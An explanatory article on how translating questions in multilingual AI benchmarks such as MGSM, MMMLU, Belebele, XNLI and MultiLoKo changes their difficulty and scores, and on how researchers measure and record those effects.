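# Translated questions in multilingual AI benchmarks: how translation changes scores and how to record it

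## What is a translated benchmark question, and how common are they?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers use to measure what an AI model can do. An item is one of those questions together with its answer options or reference answer. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of items that the model gets right. If every item has four options, blind guessing scores about 25%, so the useful part of the scale starts there.

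The benchmarks that appear most often on leaderboards are all in English, as Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues (2025) note in *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape*. Many tests in other languages come from two of them, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general and academic knowledge) and GSM8K (school maths word problems). A developer who wants to test a model in Thai or Swahili can commission new questions in that language or translate the English ones. A native item is a question originally written in the language used to test the model, while a translated item is based on a version in another language, called the source language.

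A model's language gap is its accuracy in one language minus its accuracy in English on a stated set of items. One early example comes from *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), which introduced MGSM, a translated set of 250 GSM8K problems. Google's PaLM model, writing out its reasoning in English each time, solved 62.4% of the problems in English and 44.4% in Swahili. The gap is −18 percentage points, or 45 problems out of 250. Some of it may come from PaLM's weaker Swahili and some from changes introduced in translation, but the amount due to each can't be determined from the scores alone.

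### Why developers translate

The most obvious reason to translate benchmark questions is cost. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) describes translating five English benchmarks into 20 European languages with DeepL, a commercial machine translation service, which produced 100 test sets without anyone writing a new question. A closely related reason is coverage. Many of the languages in Belebele, a translated reading test in 122 language variants, had no language-understanding benchmark before it.

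The other reason for translating questions is to compare scores across languages. Developers can do this with parallel items, which are versions of the same item in two or more languages. Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *The Belebele Benchmark*, give comparison as their main reason for writing the questions in English and translating them. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) points out that in MGSM a model has to go through the same reasoning steps in every language to reach the answer.

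*MKQA* (Longpre, Lu and Daiber, 2020) argues against native questions, citing TyDi, a benchmark for which speakers of each language wrote their own questions. The share of its questions answered by the accompanying passage ranges from 22% in Korean to 69% in Arabic, so if a model does worse in Korean, nobody can tell whether the model or the question set is responsible. Longpre and colleagues grant that TyDi's questions are more natural and culturally authentic. They instead translated 10,000 English search queries into 25 other languages and dialects, after finding that place or culture would make fewer than 4% of the answers wrong.

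Researchers in educational testing reached a similar view long before language models existed. Hambleton, in *Adapting Achievement Tests into Multiple Languages for International Assessments*, lists as a myth the belief that adapting an existing test is always better than writing a new one. A new test may be easier to make and more relevant when nobody intends to compare groups. Translation is inexpensive and reaches many languages, but its distinctive benefit is that it lets people compare groups, which depends on the two versions being the same test.

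### One item by four routes

An invented benchmark item reads, "A sandwich costs $4.00. Sales tax is 5%. How much does the cashier charge?" The options are $3.80, $4.00, $4.05 and $4.20. The right answer is $4.20, because American shops add sales tax at the till. The table shows the item's translation into German.

| Route | Possible German wording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | Ein Sandwich kostet 4,00 $. Die Umsatzsteuer beträgt 5 %. Wie viel verlangt die Kassiererin? | The language and the decimal comma; the cashier becomes a woman |
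| Machine translation, with an error | Ein Sandwich kostet 4,00 $. Die Umsatzsteuer beträgt 5 %. Wie viel lädt der Kassierer auf? | "Charge" takes the sense it has with batteries |
| Post-editing | Ein Sandwich kostet 4,00 $. Die Umsatzsteuer beträgt 5 %. Wie viel verlangt der Kassierer? | An editor repairs the verb and leaves the rest of the draft |
| Localisation | Ein belegtes Brötchen kostet 4,00 €. Der Lieferdienst schlägt 5 % auf. Wie viel berechnet er? | Euros, a local snack and a delivery surcharge replace the American details |

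Human translation means that a person writes the new version without a machine draft. The translation here is accurate, but German shop prices already include the tax, so a German reader could reasonably answer $4.00, which the answer key marks as wrong. MGSM's professional translators signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation, and the vendor checked for it by comparing their wording with the output of popular translation systems.

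Machine translation covers any automatic method, whether a dedicated system such as DeepL or a general language model (LLM translation). A good system might well produce the same sentence as the human translator. The error in the table is the kind a weaker system makes. Post-editing, in which a person corrects the machine's draft, is meant to catch such errors. But an editor who checks only for accuracy will approve the tax sentence, because it is a correct translation. Editors may also review only some of the items, leaving the rest as raw machine output.

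Localisation fixes the tax problem by replacing names, units, institutions or whole questions to suit the new audience. The arithmetic (4.00 × 1.05) and the answer key stay the same, but the German question is no longer quite equivalent to the English one. Vintar and colleagues report that the developers of two Slovene tests of pragmatics (how people understand implied meaning) adapted cultural references and occasionally rewrote an example completely. *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026) describes a project in which the European Commission's translation service is working with a network of university translation programmes to localise MMLU into 11 languages. A fully native benchmark is written in the target language from the start, so it needs no translation or localisation. ITALIC, for instance, draws 10,000 Italian items from the exam materials of Italian public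 bodies.

Developers also produce questions in different ways within one benchmark. European-IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, covers 50 languages. The provenance list in *EuroAlpaca* (2026) groups them into three tiers: ten languages curated by native speakers or professional translators, ten localised and verified, and 30 machine-translated with localisation. An average over all 50 languages combines scores from all three tiers.

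### From English and into English

Almost everything so far concerns from-English translation. The best-known cases differ in size and subject:

- MMMLU is OpenAI's multilingual version of the MMLU test set, which professional translators put into 14 languages, according to Makaryan (2024), in *Testing AI Performance in Multiple Languages*.
- MGSM carries its 250 maths problems into ten languages, from French to Telugu, and keeps every answer in Arabic numerals.
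- Belebele has 900 four-option questions on 488 short passages, all of them translated by people fluent in English and the target language.

Questions written in other languages can be translated into English. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between benchmarks that developers translated from English and those they built from regional sources, such as EXAMS, which uses high school exams, and INCLUDE, which covers 44 languages. An evaluator who wants such an exam question in English has to translate it, as they would questions about local knowledge like those in *MultiLoKo* (2025), which covers 31 languages. Among tests for people, Israel's admissions tests are first written in Hebrew, and the national testing institute adapts them into English and four other languages.

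The direction of translation affects how a change in score can be interpreted. Translating a question from English usually puts it in a language in which the model performs less well, so that weakness and any damage from translation both lower the score. Translating a question into English puts it in what is usually the model's strongest language, so any damage from translation lowers the score while the advantage of English raises it. Both effects could then be sizeable even if the score changes little or not at all.

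Some evaluations translate questions into English only at test time, which is easy to confuse with using benchmark questions that were already translated. In the MGSM experiments, GPT-3 solved 5.6% of the Telugu problems when it read them in Telugu and reasoned in English, and 42.8% when Google Translate had first turned them into English. Those problems had originally been translated from English, so Google Translate was turning them back into their original language. The gap shows how poor GPT-3's Telugu was in 2022, but it can't be used to predict how a model would score on the English translation of a question first written in Telugu.

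### Equal meaning and equal difficulty

Two versions of a test item have measurement equivalence when test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of answering correctly on either version. *Equivalence in multilanguage mathematics assessment* (2023) calls this the functional view of equivalence because it concerns how the versions work on test-takers. Testers call a failure of this condition differential item functioning.

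Questions with the same meaning in different languages aren't necessarily equally difficult, though benchmark developers sometimes infer that they are. Bandarkar and colleagues write that Belebele's passages, questions and answers match in meaning and formality, and conclude that the test is equally challenging in all languages. Even the match in meaning needs to be checked item by item. In the sample they print to show it, the second Khmer question asks what damage a former Australian government expected from ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, but the answer options are about insects. The error may exist only in the printed figure, but a reader who doesn't know Khmer wouldn't notice it.

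Smaller shifts are probably more typical. One MKQA item asks in English "who produces the most pistachios in the world", and the answer is Iran. The Vietnamese version asks which country produces the most, which narrows the possible answers. The Hong Kong Chinese version asks for the person with the highest output, which wrongly suggests that the answer is a person. A bilingual reviewer could defend either translation.

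Translation can change an item's difficulty even when the wording is correct. Hambleton reports a study that translated American maths items into Chinese, including one that asked for an estimate of 98 times 11. Chinese eighth-graders did disproportionately badly on the estimation items because their curriculum did not teach estimation. The translators had missed the problem, and only a field test revealed it. *Translating Tests* groups such failures by whether they arise in the concept being tested, in the way the test is administered, or in a single item, often through a poor choice of words.

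For AI models, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested the condition directly. They gave MGSM in 11 languages to 102 models, and Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, in seven languages to 103 models. For each language they then fitted a standard psychometric model in which the chance that model *i* answers item *j* correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − bⱼ)),

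where θᵢ is the model's ability and bⱼ the item's difficulty. Under measurement equivalence, bⱼ is the same in both languages once the two difficulty scales line up. To line them up, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors. This removes any handicap that applies to a language as a whole. They then asked which of the remaining items had still become easier or harder than in English.

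On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of the tested items had shifted, ranging from 34% to 63% depending on the language. On Global MMLU, the average was 31.8%, but it reached 69% in Swahili. Across both benchmarks, the typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

These numbers are large, but they may include items that were translated well. The method would flag even a flawless Swahili item if it contained a word that was rare in most models' training data. All the models were also small, with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models that are better at Swahili might show fewer shifts. The result does show, at least for small models, that professional translation alone does not make items interchangeable across languages.

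### How common translated items are

The most detailed count comes from *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026). The October 2026 audit covers 51 benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. The team found the benchmarks through literature searches, leaderboards and community repositories. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each paper and recorded the datasets, their languages and whether the content was translated, with a supporting passage and a confidence rating for each judgement. Human reviewers checked the entries against the papers and dataset pages. Because 22 of the benchmarks are wholly or partly collections of older datasets, the team counted each dataset-language pair only once.

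Of these dataset-language pairs, 56% are translated from English, 36% are native and 8% are partly adapted. Counting whole datasets gives a different picture:

| Unit of counting | Native or original | Translated from English | Adapted or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset-language pairs | 36% | 56% | 8% |
| Datasets | 53% | 35% | 12% |

Both rows are right, and they differ because translated datasets tend to cover many languages and native ones few. For example, ten native datasets in one language each and one translated dataset in 40 languages would be 91% native when counted by dataset and 80% translated when counted by dataset-language pair. Counting by pair is more useful for someone who wants to know what sort of test is available in a particular language.

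The choice of unit also explains most of the apparent conflict with *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that most multilingual benchmarks are not translated. Of the 2,024 papers it classified from 2021 to 2024, 61.4% used no translation, 13.2% used human translation, 8.8% Google Translate, 5.0% OpenAI's GPT models and 1.9% DeepL. It counted papers, which are closer to datasets than to dataset-language pairs, and its 61.4% is not far from the 53% in the audit.

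The audit finds that benchmarks rely most on translation in Europe and East Asia, and that the native share is highest in Sub-Saharan Africa. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute the African result to datasets that developers built from scratch for African languages. Their examples include MasakhaNER, which tests the recognition of names in African-language text, and IrokoBench. The explanation fits IrokoBench less well, because part of it translates MGSM's English maths problems into African languages. Despite the high native share in Sub-Saharan Africa, the languages with the least data are poorly served. Only about 20% of pairs are native in the lowest of the audit's six resource classes, against about 40% in the highest.

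The 56% is an uncertain estimate for the whole field because the sample is not random, and about fifteen of the 51 benchmarks deal specifically with Indian languages. The reviewers also judged translation status once per dataset, which suits Belebele but not a benchmark like European-IFEval, where the method changes from one language to the next. Counting the benchmarks that exist is also a poor way to tell which ones developers use. The same team examined 23 recent model releases and found that 35% reported no multilingual dataset. MGSM, with four mentions, was among the three most common, while native benchmarks such as MILU, for Indian languages, hardly appeared.

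## How can translation make a question easier or harder?

Dhar and colleagues could show which items changed in difficulty between languages, but not why. An item's difficulty can change in at least seven ways. Some lower a model's score, others raise it, and several can affect the same item.

### Changed meaning

The most obvious cause is mistranslation, which happens with human translators too. In one English MGSM problem, glasses cost $5 each, but "every second glass" costs only 60% of that. The German version says "jedes weitere Glas", which means "each additional glass". For 16 glasses, the total is $64 under the English rule and $50 under the German one. The answer key keeps the English result, so a model that reads the German correctly is marked wrong. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* lists other German mistranslations. One omits the "not" from a question about how many girls are not in the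 scouts, and another changes an orange that costs 5 less than a watermelon to one that costs five times less.

Machine translation adds errors that a person would rarely make. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) gives examples from Ukrainian versions of MMLU. In one, the option "Only I", where the I is a Roman numeral pointing to a numbered statement, became "only me". In the worst case, a translated item is a completely different question from its source. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, checked 228 items from the Chinese part of MMMLU and found two such items, both in world history.

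A translation that changes a question's meaning doesn't always lower scores. One German MGSM item has "Thursday" where the English has "Tuesday", which strictly speaking makes the problem unsolvable, but most models inferred the intended meaning and answered correctly. The researchers looked for bad translations among items that most strong models failed, so they found this one only by reading the German themselves. Such a search tends to miss errors that don't lower scores, and is even less likely to catch errors that make a question easier.

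### Lost or added ambiguity

Suppose an English question mentions a man who bought two glasses. He may have bought tumblers or spectacles, but a Spanish translator has to choose *vasos* or *gafas*. If the answer depends on which he bought, the Spanish version is easier. Translation can also make a question harder by adding an ambiguity. "Ana met Tom and carried his bag" becomes "Ana se encontró con Tom y llevó su bolso", which is good Spanish, but *su* can mean "his" or "her". A question about whose bag Ana carried now has two defensible answers.

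Some questions are ambiguous before anyone translates them. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* rewords 22 of the 250 English items in MGSM, mostly because it wasn't clear what answer was expected. One asks for a length of time without saying that the answer should be in minutes. A translator who writes "how many minutes" makes the item clearer, and models may then do better on it than on the English original for reasons unrelated to their command of either language.

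### Grammar that gives away the answer

Winogrande is a benchmark of sentences with a blank and two candidate words, written so that choosing between them requires common sense. In one item, people worry that wine will ruin the bed and the blanket, but the ___ was not ruined. Both words fit the English grammar, but in Ukrainian the past-tense verb agrees with its subject in gender. The Ukrainian version in *MuBench* (2025), a collection of benchmarks machine-translated into 61 languages, has a neuter verb. "Bed" is neuter in Ukrainian and "blanket" is feminine, so a model can answer from the grammar alone.

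MuBench's translation prompt included an instruction not to reveal or imply the correct answer, but the gender of the verb ending still hinted at it. Yukhymenko and colleagues avoided this by printing the verb with all four possible endings in brackets. This hides the gender, but the result doesn't look like ordinary Ukrainian.

Scores can rise even when a new translation removes a hint. When Yukhymenko and colleagues retranslated Winogrande into eight languages, four mid-sized models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than on the older translations. The new versions differ in many other ways, so better wording elsewhere could have outweighed the lost hint. It's also possible that weaker models weren't using the hint. Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.5% on MuBench's older Ukrainian version, about what guessing would give, and 54.9% on the new one. Gemma 3 12B had the highest score on the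 old version, 61.9%, and fell to 58.0%. That fits the idea that only a model with decent Ukrainian can use hints in Ukrainian grammar, though a drop of four points on 1,267 items is weak evidence.

Yukhymenko and colleagues treat the higher scores as further evidence that their translations are better. Their example shows that this inference is risky, because a translation that leaks the answer also raises scores.

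### Parts translated separately

Many pipelines send the question and its options to the translation system as separate texts, which can create mismatches between them. Yukhymenko and colleagues found such mismatches in Global MMLU and in Okapi, a set of benchmarks that ChatGPT translated into 26 languages. One Okapi item comes from HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage. The passage breaks off at "We", and the correct ending should continue with "then see a replay". The Ukrainian translation of that ending has "then we see", so the completed sentence repeats its subject. The wrong endings don't have this error, so a model that selects the most natural continuation may reject the correct one.

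*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) showed that translating the parts of each test item separately can distort a whole benchmark. Each item in XNLI, the benchmark it studied, has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Professional translators translated the premises and hypotheses independently from English into 14 other languages.

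In an invented example, "The doctor bought a car" implies "The doctor owns a car", and both sentences contain "doctor" and "car". One translator might translate the first as "El médico compró un coche", and another might translate the second as "El doctor tiene un automóvil". Both translations are correct, but they have no nouns in common. Earlier research had found that models for this task treat shared words as a sign of entailment, so they would probably miss some entailments in Spanish that they would catch in English.

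To test for such effects, Artetxe and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an English model, and XLM-R, which covers 100 languages, on either the original English examples or machine-translated versions of them. Some versions were translated into Spanish or Finnish and back into English, which gave slightly different wording. Others were left in Spanish or Finnish. The table shows average accuracy over XNLI's 15 languages, including English.

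| Training text | RoBERTa, test items machine-translated into English | XLM-R, test items in their own language |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 77.7% | 81.0% |
| English, by way of Spanish | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| English, by way of Finnish | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| Spanish | not applicable | 82.9% |
| Finnish | not applicable | 83.4% |

Training on translated text helped in every row. The Finnish results are the most informative because XNLI doesn't include Finnish, so the models can't have gained by practising the language of the test. They didn't gain from extra data either, since each translated sentence replaced its original.

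Artetxe and colleagues found that the benefit of training on translations appeared only when the test items were also translations. Every existing non-English benchmark for the task was a translation, so they had native speakers write 2,490 new items in Spanish. On these, XLM-R scored essentially the same after ordinary training (81.0%) as after training on translations (80.8% to 81.4%). Professional translators then translated the Spanish items into English. On that version, RoBERTa's score rose from 78.7% to 80.5% when it had trained on English that had been translated into Finnish and back.

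The models' errors suggest that shared words are the cause. A third of XNLI's items are entailments. After ordinary training, XLM-R answered "entailment" 32.4% of the time in English but only 27.0% in the other languages, and it chose "neutral" too often. Training on English that had been translated into Finnish and back raised the 27.0% to 33.1%. The same training raised RoBERTa's score from 64.9% to 80.6% on a separate English test built to mislead models with shared words, but made it considerably worse at antonyms and numerical reasoning.

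Artetxe and colleagues inferred the loss of shared words from this behaviour rather than counting the words. Results on the question-answering benchmarks XQuAD and MLQA provide some support for the inference. Their translators could see the relevant passage while translating each question, and training on translated text did not clearly improve models' results when they read the items in the target language.

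XNLI's language gaps were therefore partly an effect of translation, and XLM-R was better at other languages than its scores indicated. It is less clear whether translation damaged the test. Shared words are a poor reason to conclude that one sentence implies another, and Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge that the original English items might have been flawed and that translation happened to fix them. The size of the effect was also measured on models trained for this one task on one English dataset, so it can't be assumed to be the same for current general-purpose models.

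### Simpler and more regular wording

Translators tend to write more simply, conventionally and explicitly than people who write from scratch. Linguists call these habits, together with traces of the source language, translationese. A translator may turn a long sentence with an unusual verb into a shorter one with a common verb, which is easier to process.

*The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) examines how this affects translation systems' scores. It uses three years of test sets from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, covering 17 translation directions. The organisers built each set from text originally written in the source language and text translated into it from the target language. In the 2017 Chinese-to-English set, 1,000 sentences were originally Chinese. The other 1,001 were English sentences that a person had translated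 into Chinese, so the competing systems were translating translationese back into English.

Human raters scored each output from 0 to 100. In all 17 directions, the best systems scored higher on translationese than on original text, but the size of the advantage varied widely. For English to Turkish in 2017, the top score was 40.0 on original text and 65.2 on translationese. For Russian to English in 2018, the difference was 0.1 points. Translationese tended to help more in directions where the systems were weaker.

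Some rankings also changed when Zhang and Toral counted only the original text. One Russian-to-English system rose from fifth place in the 2016 ranking to a tie for first. Most other changes were among systems whose scores were too close to separate statistically.

The two halves of a WMT set contain different news stories, and the raters judged each output against a reference text that was a translation for one half and original writing for the other. Either difference could account for part of the result. Translating a sentence is also a different task from answering a question about it. It seems plausible that simpler wording makes a reading question easier, but these experiments don't show it.

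*Translation Deserves Better* (2024) suggests that simpler wording can be harder for a model that isn't used to it. The study used questions about pictures that Google's translation system had translated into English for English-only models. A classifier trained to tell human English from machine-translated English sorted the questions into human-like and machine-like groups. The machine-like questions had a less varied vocabulary, yet a model trained on human-written questions got 48.6% of them right, compared with 53.6% of the human-like ones. When the same model was trained on machine-translated questions, the difference shrank from 5.0 points to 1.9.

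Translation errors don't seem to explain most of this. Two Korean speakers checked 200 translated questions that the model answered correctly only after training on machine-translated text, and found no serious mistakes in more than 60% of them. This sample probably makes style look more important than it is, because retraining is unlikely to help the model answer a question whose meaning was lost in translation.

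### Source-language phrasing that a model recognises

Translations often keep wording or sentence structure from the original, which a model trained mostly on English may recognize. For example, an English item might say that an old man "kicked the bucket" and ask what happened to him. A literal Spanish version says "pateó el cubo", which tells a Spanish reader that he kicked a pail, because the Spanish idiom is *estirar la pata* (to stretch out one's leg). A model that knows the English idiom may well choose "he died" and be marked correct, even though the translation is wrong. The usual traces of English are subtler, such as English word order or a stock exam phrase translated word for word.

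If such clues mattered a great deal, models built mainly around English should have an advantage on translated tests. Lin and colleagues looked for this advantage on their 228 Chinese MMMLU items. Three OpenAI models averaged 70.5%, three models tuned for Chinese averaged 69.4%, and three mid-sized models, including Llama and Qwen, averaged 75.0%. These scores show no sign of an English advantage, but the models differ in so many other ways that a small one could easily go unnoticed.

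### Source items seen in training

The last mechanism is memorisation, which hardly depends on the quality of the translation. The English items in MMLU and GSM8K have been public for years, and a model trained on one of these questions and its answer may recall the answer when the question is asked in Thai. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites a study in which models recalled memorised English material when prompted in other languages, including some with little training data.

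In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) deliberately overtrained two models on translated test items, one language at a time, and then tested them on the English originals. LLaMA3-8B's score on MMLU rose from 63.8% to between 65.3% (after training on German) and 80.6% (Spanish). On MathQA, a maths benchmark, its score rose from 42.0% to at least 81.7% whichever language it had trained on. Results on a third benchmark were erratic, and training on the Korean version lowered the English score, perhaps because the translation was poor. Three standard methods for detecting leaked test data flagged one of the 42 combinations of model, benchmark and language.

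*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) describes a similar effect in machine translation. The researchers trained a model on test sentences from FLORES, a parallel translation benchmark, using only language pairs that included English. The model then improved on most pairs it had never seen, by up to 16 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely the wording matches a reference translation. It had apparently memorised sentences in the target language and could produce them from any source language. Scores on COMET, which depends less on exact wording, fell for most pairs.

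Both experiments deliberately exposed models to test items, so they show what can happen, not how often it does. To look for signs of exposure in current models, Uppadhyay and colleagues compared performance on benchmark items with performance on nine paraphrases of each. A model that does notably better on the original wording has probably seen it before. They found signs of this in 45.5% of the model-language combinations they tested on MGSM, but in only 2.0% on MMMLU.

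The low figure for MMMLU doesn't show that models haven't memorized the English source, because each comparison stays within one language. A model that remembers the English question should do about equally well on a Thai item and its Thai paraphrase, so the test would not detect this. Uppadhyay and colleagues also warn that a language model wrote the paraphrases and that their quality varies between languages, so low rates in some languages may reflect a weak test.

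### Two effects in one score

Lin and colleagues put the opposing effects into a formula. For a given model and language,

observed score − natural score = T + E.

The natural score is what the model would get if someone had written the same items naturally in that language. T is the cue effect, the points a model gains from traces of the source language. Lin and colleagues call T the "translation tax", although it raises scores. E is the error effect, the points the model loses because the translation distorts the meaning, so it is normally negative.

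Suppose a model scores 70% on a translated test and would have scored 68% on the natural version, so T and E add up to +2 points. The translation might have no errors and a few cues that raise the score by 2 points, or it might have errors that lower the score by 8 points and cues that raise it by 10. The second translation is much worse, but the score is the same, so comparing the translated and natural scores can't determine T and E separately.

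The natural score is also unknown in practice, and any substitute for it introduces other differences. Chinese exam questions are natural, but they cover other topics. Translating the items back into English adds a second round of translation errors. Lin and colleagues also had a language model rate 30 items for visible English cues, to see whether the ratings predicted the results. They could use 26 of the items, and 25 of those showed no difference in results to predict.

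Separating T from E requires a comparison that changes only one of them. For instance, an editor could correct every error of meaning but keep the foreign-sounding phrasing, though the bucket example shows that this isn't always possible.

T and E also leave out some effects on scores. The Ukrainian verb raises scores, but the hint comes from Ukrainian grammar, not from leftover English. Memory of the English item would probably help a model just as much on a naturally written version, so the subtraction cancels it out. A translated benchmark could therefore give inflated scores even if T and E were both zero.

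### Rewriting the Chinese wording

Lin and colleagues' "naturalisation test" came closest to a clean comparison. They told DeepSeek's chat model to rewrite 119 Chinese MMMLU items in more natural Chinese without changing the meaning, difficulty, technical terms, answer or order of the options. GPT-4o checked the results, and six models then answered both versions.

The analysis compares items with high and low "translation residue", sorted by how three OpenAI models answered them; nobody graded the wording. An item counted as high-residue if all three models answered it correctly in English and at least one failed it in Chinese, and as low-residue if all three answered both versions correctly. The table gives the change in accuracy after rewriting, where +0.103 means a gain of 10.3 percentage points. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

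| Items | Five models | With GLM-4.5 added | Five models, only items that two human checkers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-residue | +0.103 | +0.112 | +0.125 |
| Low-residue | −0.015 | −0.006 | −0.023 |
| All | +0.025 (−0.017 to +0.071) | +0.039 (+0.010 to +0.070) | +0.009 (−0.042 to +0.068) |

A positive number means that the models did better on natural Chinese than on the translated wording. The cue effect predicts the opposite, since removing traces of English that helped the models should lower their scores. On the high-residue items, the harm from translation seems to outweigh any help, either because awkward Chinese is hard for models too or because DeepSeek corrected some mistakes as it rewrote. Over all items, the gain is too small to distinguish from zero unless GLM-4.5 is included.

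GLM-4.5 is a doubtful case because of a bug. In the first run, the rewritten items showed each option letter twice ("A. A. text"), while the original items showed it once. An earlier draft reported that rewriting affected English-centred and Chinese-tuned models differently. After Lin and colleagues removed the extra letters and reran the test, this difference disappeared (−0.001). However, GLM-4.5 now gave a readable answer letter only 34% of the time on the rewritten items, and Lin and colleagues left the model out of the main result. The gap between high- and low-residue items remained after the correction.

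The rewriting was mostly sound, but the automatic check was too lenient. GPT-4o passed all 119 items. Two people then reviewed 50 of them. One of the paper's authors rejected a single item, which had lost the list of statements it asked about and could no longer be answered. The second reviewer, who was independent, passed 46. The figures for the items that both reviewers accepted come from a small sample, since the 50 included only 13 high-residue items before any were rejected.

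The way Lin and colleagues chose the items is a bigger problem. Models sometimes get a question wrong by chance, and a rewrite gives them another try. Every high-residue item had at least one failure in Chinese, so some improvement was likely whatever the rewrite changed. The three OpenAI models had no failures on the low-residue items, so their scores there could only stay level or fall, assuming the comparison reused the same Chinese answers. Chance alone would therefore produce a gain in the first group and a slight loss in the second. Lin and colleagues did not use DeepSeek or Qwen to define the groups, so those models' results on each group would be a fairer test. A control rewrite that changed a few words without making the Chinese more natural would show how much of the +0.103 comes from the selection alone.

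## Do questions translated into English measure the same ability as the originals?

An evaluator who translates a Spanish history exam into English may want to know whether the English version works like the Spanish one, whether its translated wording works like ordinary English, or whether its scores are comparable to those from an exam written in English. Each of these needs a different comparison.

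| Comparison | Example | What differs between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| An item in its source language against its English translation | A Spanish exam question, asked in Spanish and in English | The language, and any errors in translation |
| Original English against translated English with the same content | An English question, and the version that comes back from a trip through Chinese | The wording, and any errors from two translations |
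| Items written in English against different items translated into English | An American medical exam and a translated Spanish one | The questions themselves, as well as the wording |

Most of the evidence comes from comparing questions in their original language with their English translations. A model's stronger English affects the score difference in these comparisons, but not when both versions are in English.

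### The mother tongue effect

*MultiLoKo* has 500 questions in each of 31 languages, including English. Its developers at Meta took paragraphs from each language's most visited Wikipedia pages and kept those on local topics, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden. Native speakers wrote questions with one short answer each. Other people reviewed the questions, and two more answered them to check the answer key. Human translators and Google Translate each translated the English questions into the other 30 languages and the questions in those languages into English. The main results use the public half of the benchmark, 250 questions per language.

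The benchmark's main measure of what happens in English is the mother tongue effect:

mother tongue effect = accuracy in the source language − accuracy on the English translations.

This is the language gap, calculated on questions originally written in the language. Suppose a model answers 85 of the 250 Swedish questions correctly in Swedish and 70 of them in English. Its scores are 34% and 28%, so the effect is +6 percentage points. A positive number means the model did better in the original language.

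Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored an average of 6.1 points higher in the original languages than in English over the 30 languages. The average difference was +6.4 for Llama 3.1 405B and +3.1 for GPT-4o, while two versions of Mixtral 8x22B did better in English (−2.2 and −5.4). The positive averages are a little surprising, because these models are generally much better at English than at the other languages. Gemini's difference varied from −10 to +16 between languages. Some of that variation is noise, because with 250 questions, chance alone can move the figure for one language by about 6 points either way.

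The average also doesn't show how many individual answers change. *MultiLoKo* takes the questions a model answered correctly in at least one of the two languages and defines consistency as the share it answered correctly in both. No model scored above 0.46. In the Swedish example, a score of 0.46 would mean 49 questions right in both languages, 36 only in Swedish and 21 only in English. The totals differ by 15 questions, but 57 answers would change between right and wrong.

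### What the effect mixes together

At least three things contribute to the mother tongue effect, and a rough way to write it is

mother tongue effect = K − L + D.

K is the number of points a model gains from recalling facts more easily in the language in which it learned them. L is the number it gains from having better English, and D is the number it loses through faults in the translation. The effect is K − L + D, so +6 could come from K = 8, L = 4 and D = 2, or from K = 0, L = 4 and D = 10. In the second case, the model recalls the facts no more easily in Swedish, and the translation is poor.

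*MultiLoKo*'s developers attribute the positive effects mainly to K, meaning that models fail to carry knowledge from one language to another. That is plausible, but human translation doesn't guarantee a small D. Local questions often mention people and institutions with no settled English name. An answer must also match one of the reference answers exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation. A Russian surname can have several correct English spellings, and the reference answers may not include them all.

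To separate the difficulty of the questions from the models' command of each language, the developers ranked the languages by average score, first with the questions in the original languages and then in English. The two rankings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.79, but Bengali rose from 26th to 4th and Hindi from 14th to 5th. The Bengali questions are probably not very hard, and the models scored lower on the originals because their Bengali was weak. Russian fell from 7th to 21st. Models may know these facts mainly from Russian text, or they may have lost marks on the English versions because of translation or spelling. The rankings don't show which explanation is right, and a language can also fall in rank just because others rise.

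Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an extreme example of marking distorting a result. When the developers asked it in English for a short answer, it wrote out its reasoning, and their script couldn't reliably find the answer. It scored 4.8% on the questions written in English and about as badly on those translated into English. Since the problem arose only in English, its mother tongue effect came out at +24.2 points. The developers excluded Claude from this part of the analysis because the figure didn't reflect what it knew. Including it would have raised the average effect over all models from 1.6 points to 3.7.

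Other chat models also broke the answer format, especially in English. The developers' script repaired some of these answers, but any it missed would inflate the mother tongue effect. Format errors are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because it was larger in the base version of Llama 3.1 405B than in the chat version (+6.4 against +4.0), even though the base version, which saw five worked examples, kept to the format better.

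### Local knowledge in other tests

All eleven models in *MultiLoKo* date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published results on it for newer ones. Kang and Kim (2025) made the same kind of comparison in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, using Google Translate to translate factual multiple-choice questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic benchmarks into English. Multiple choice avoids the problem of spelling. The table gives the mother tongue effect in percentage points, calculated from their results on 1,060 to 1,466 questions per language.

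| Model | Chinese | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | +10.4 | +10.4 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.9 | +7.5 | +5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.8 | +2.8 | −4.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +6.0 | +3.3 | −4.9 |

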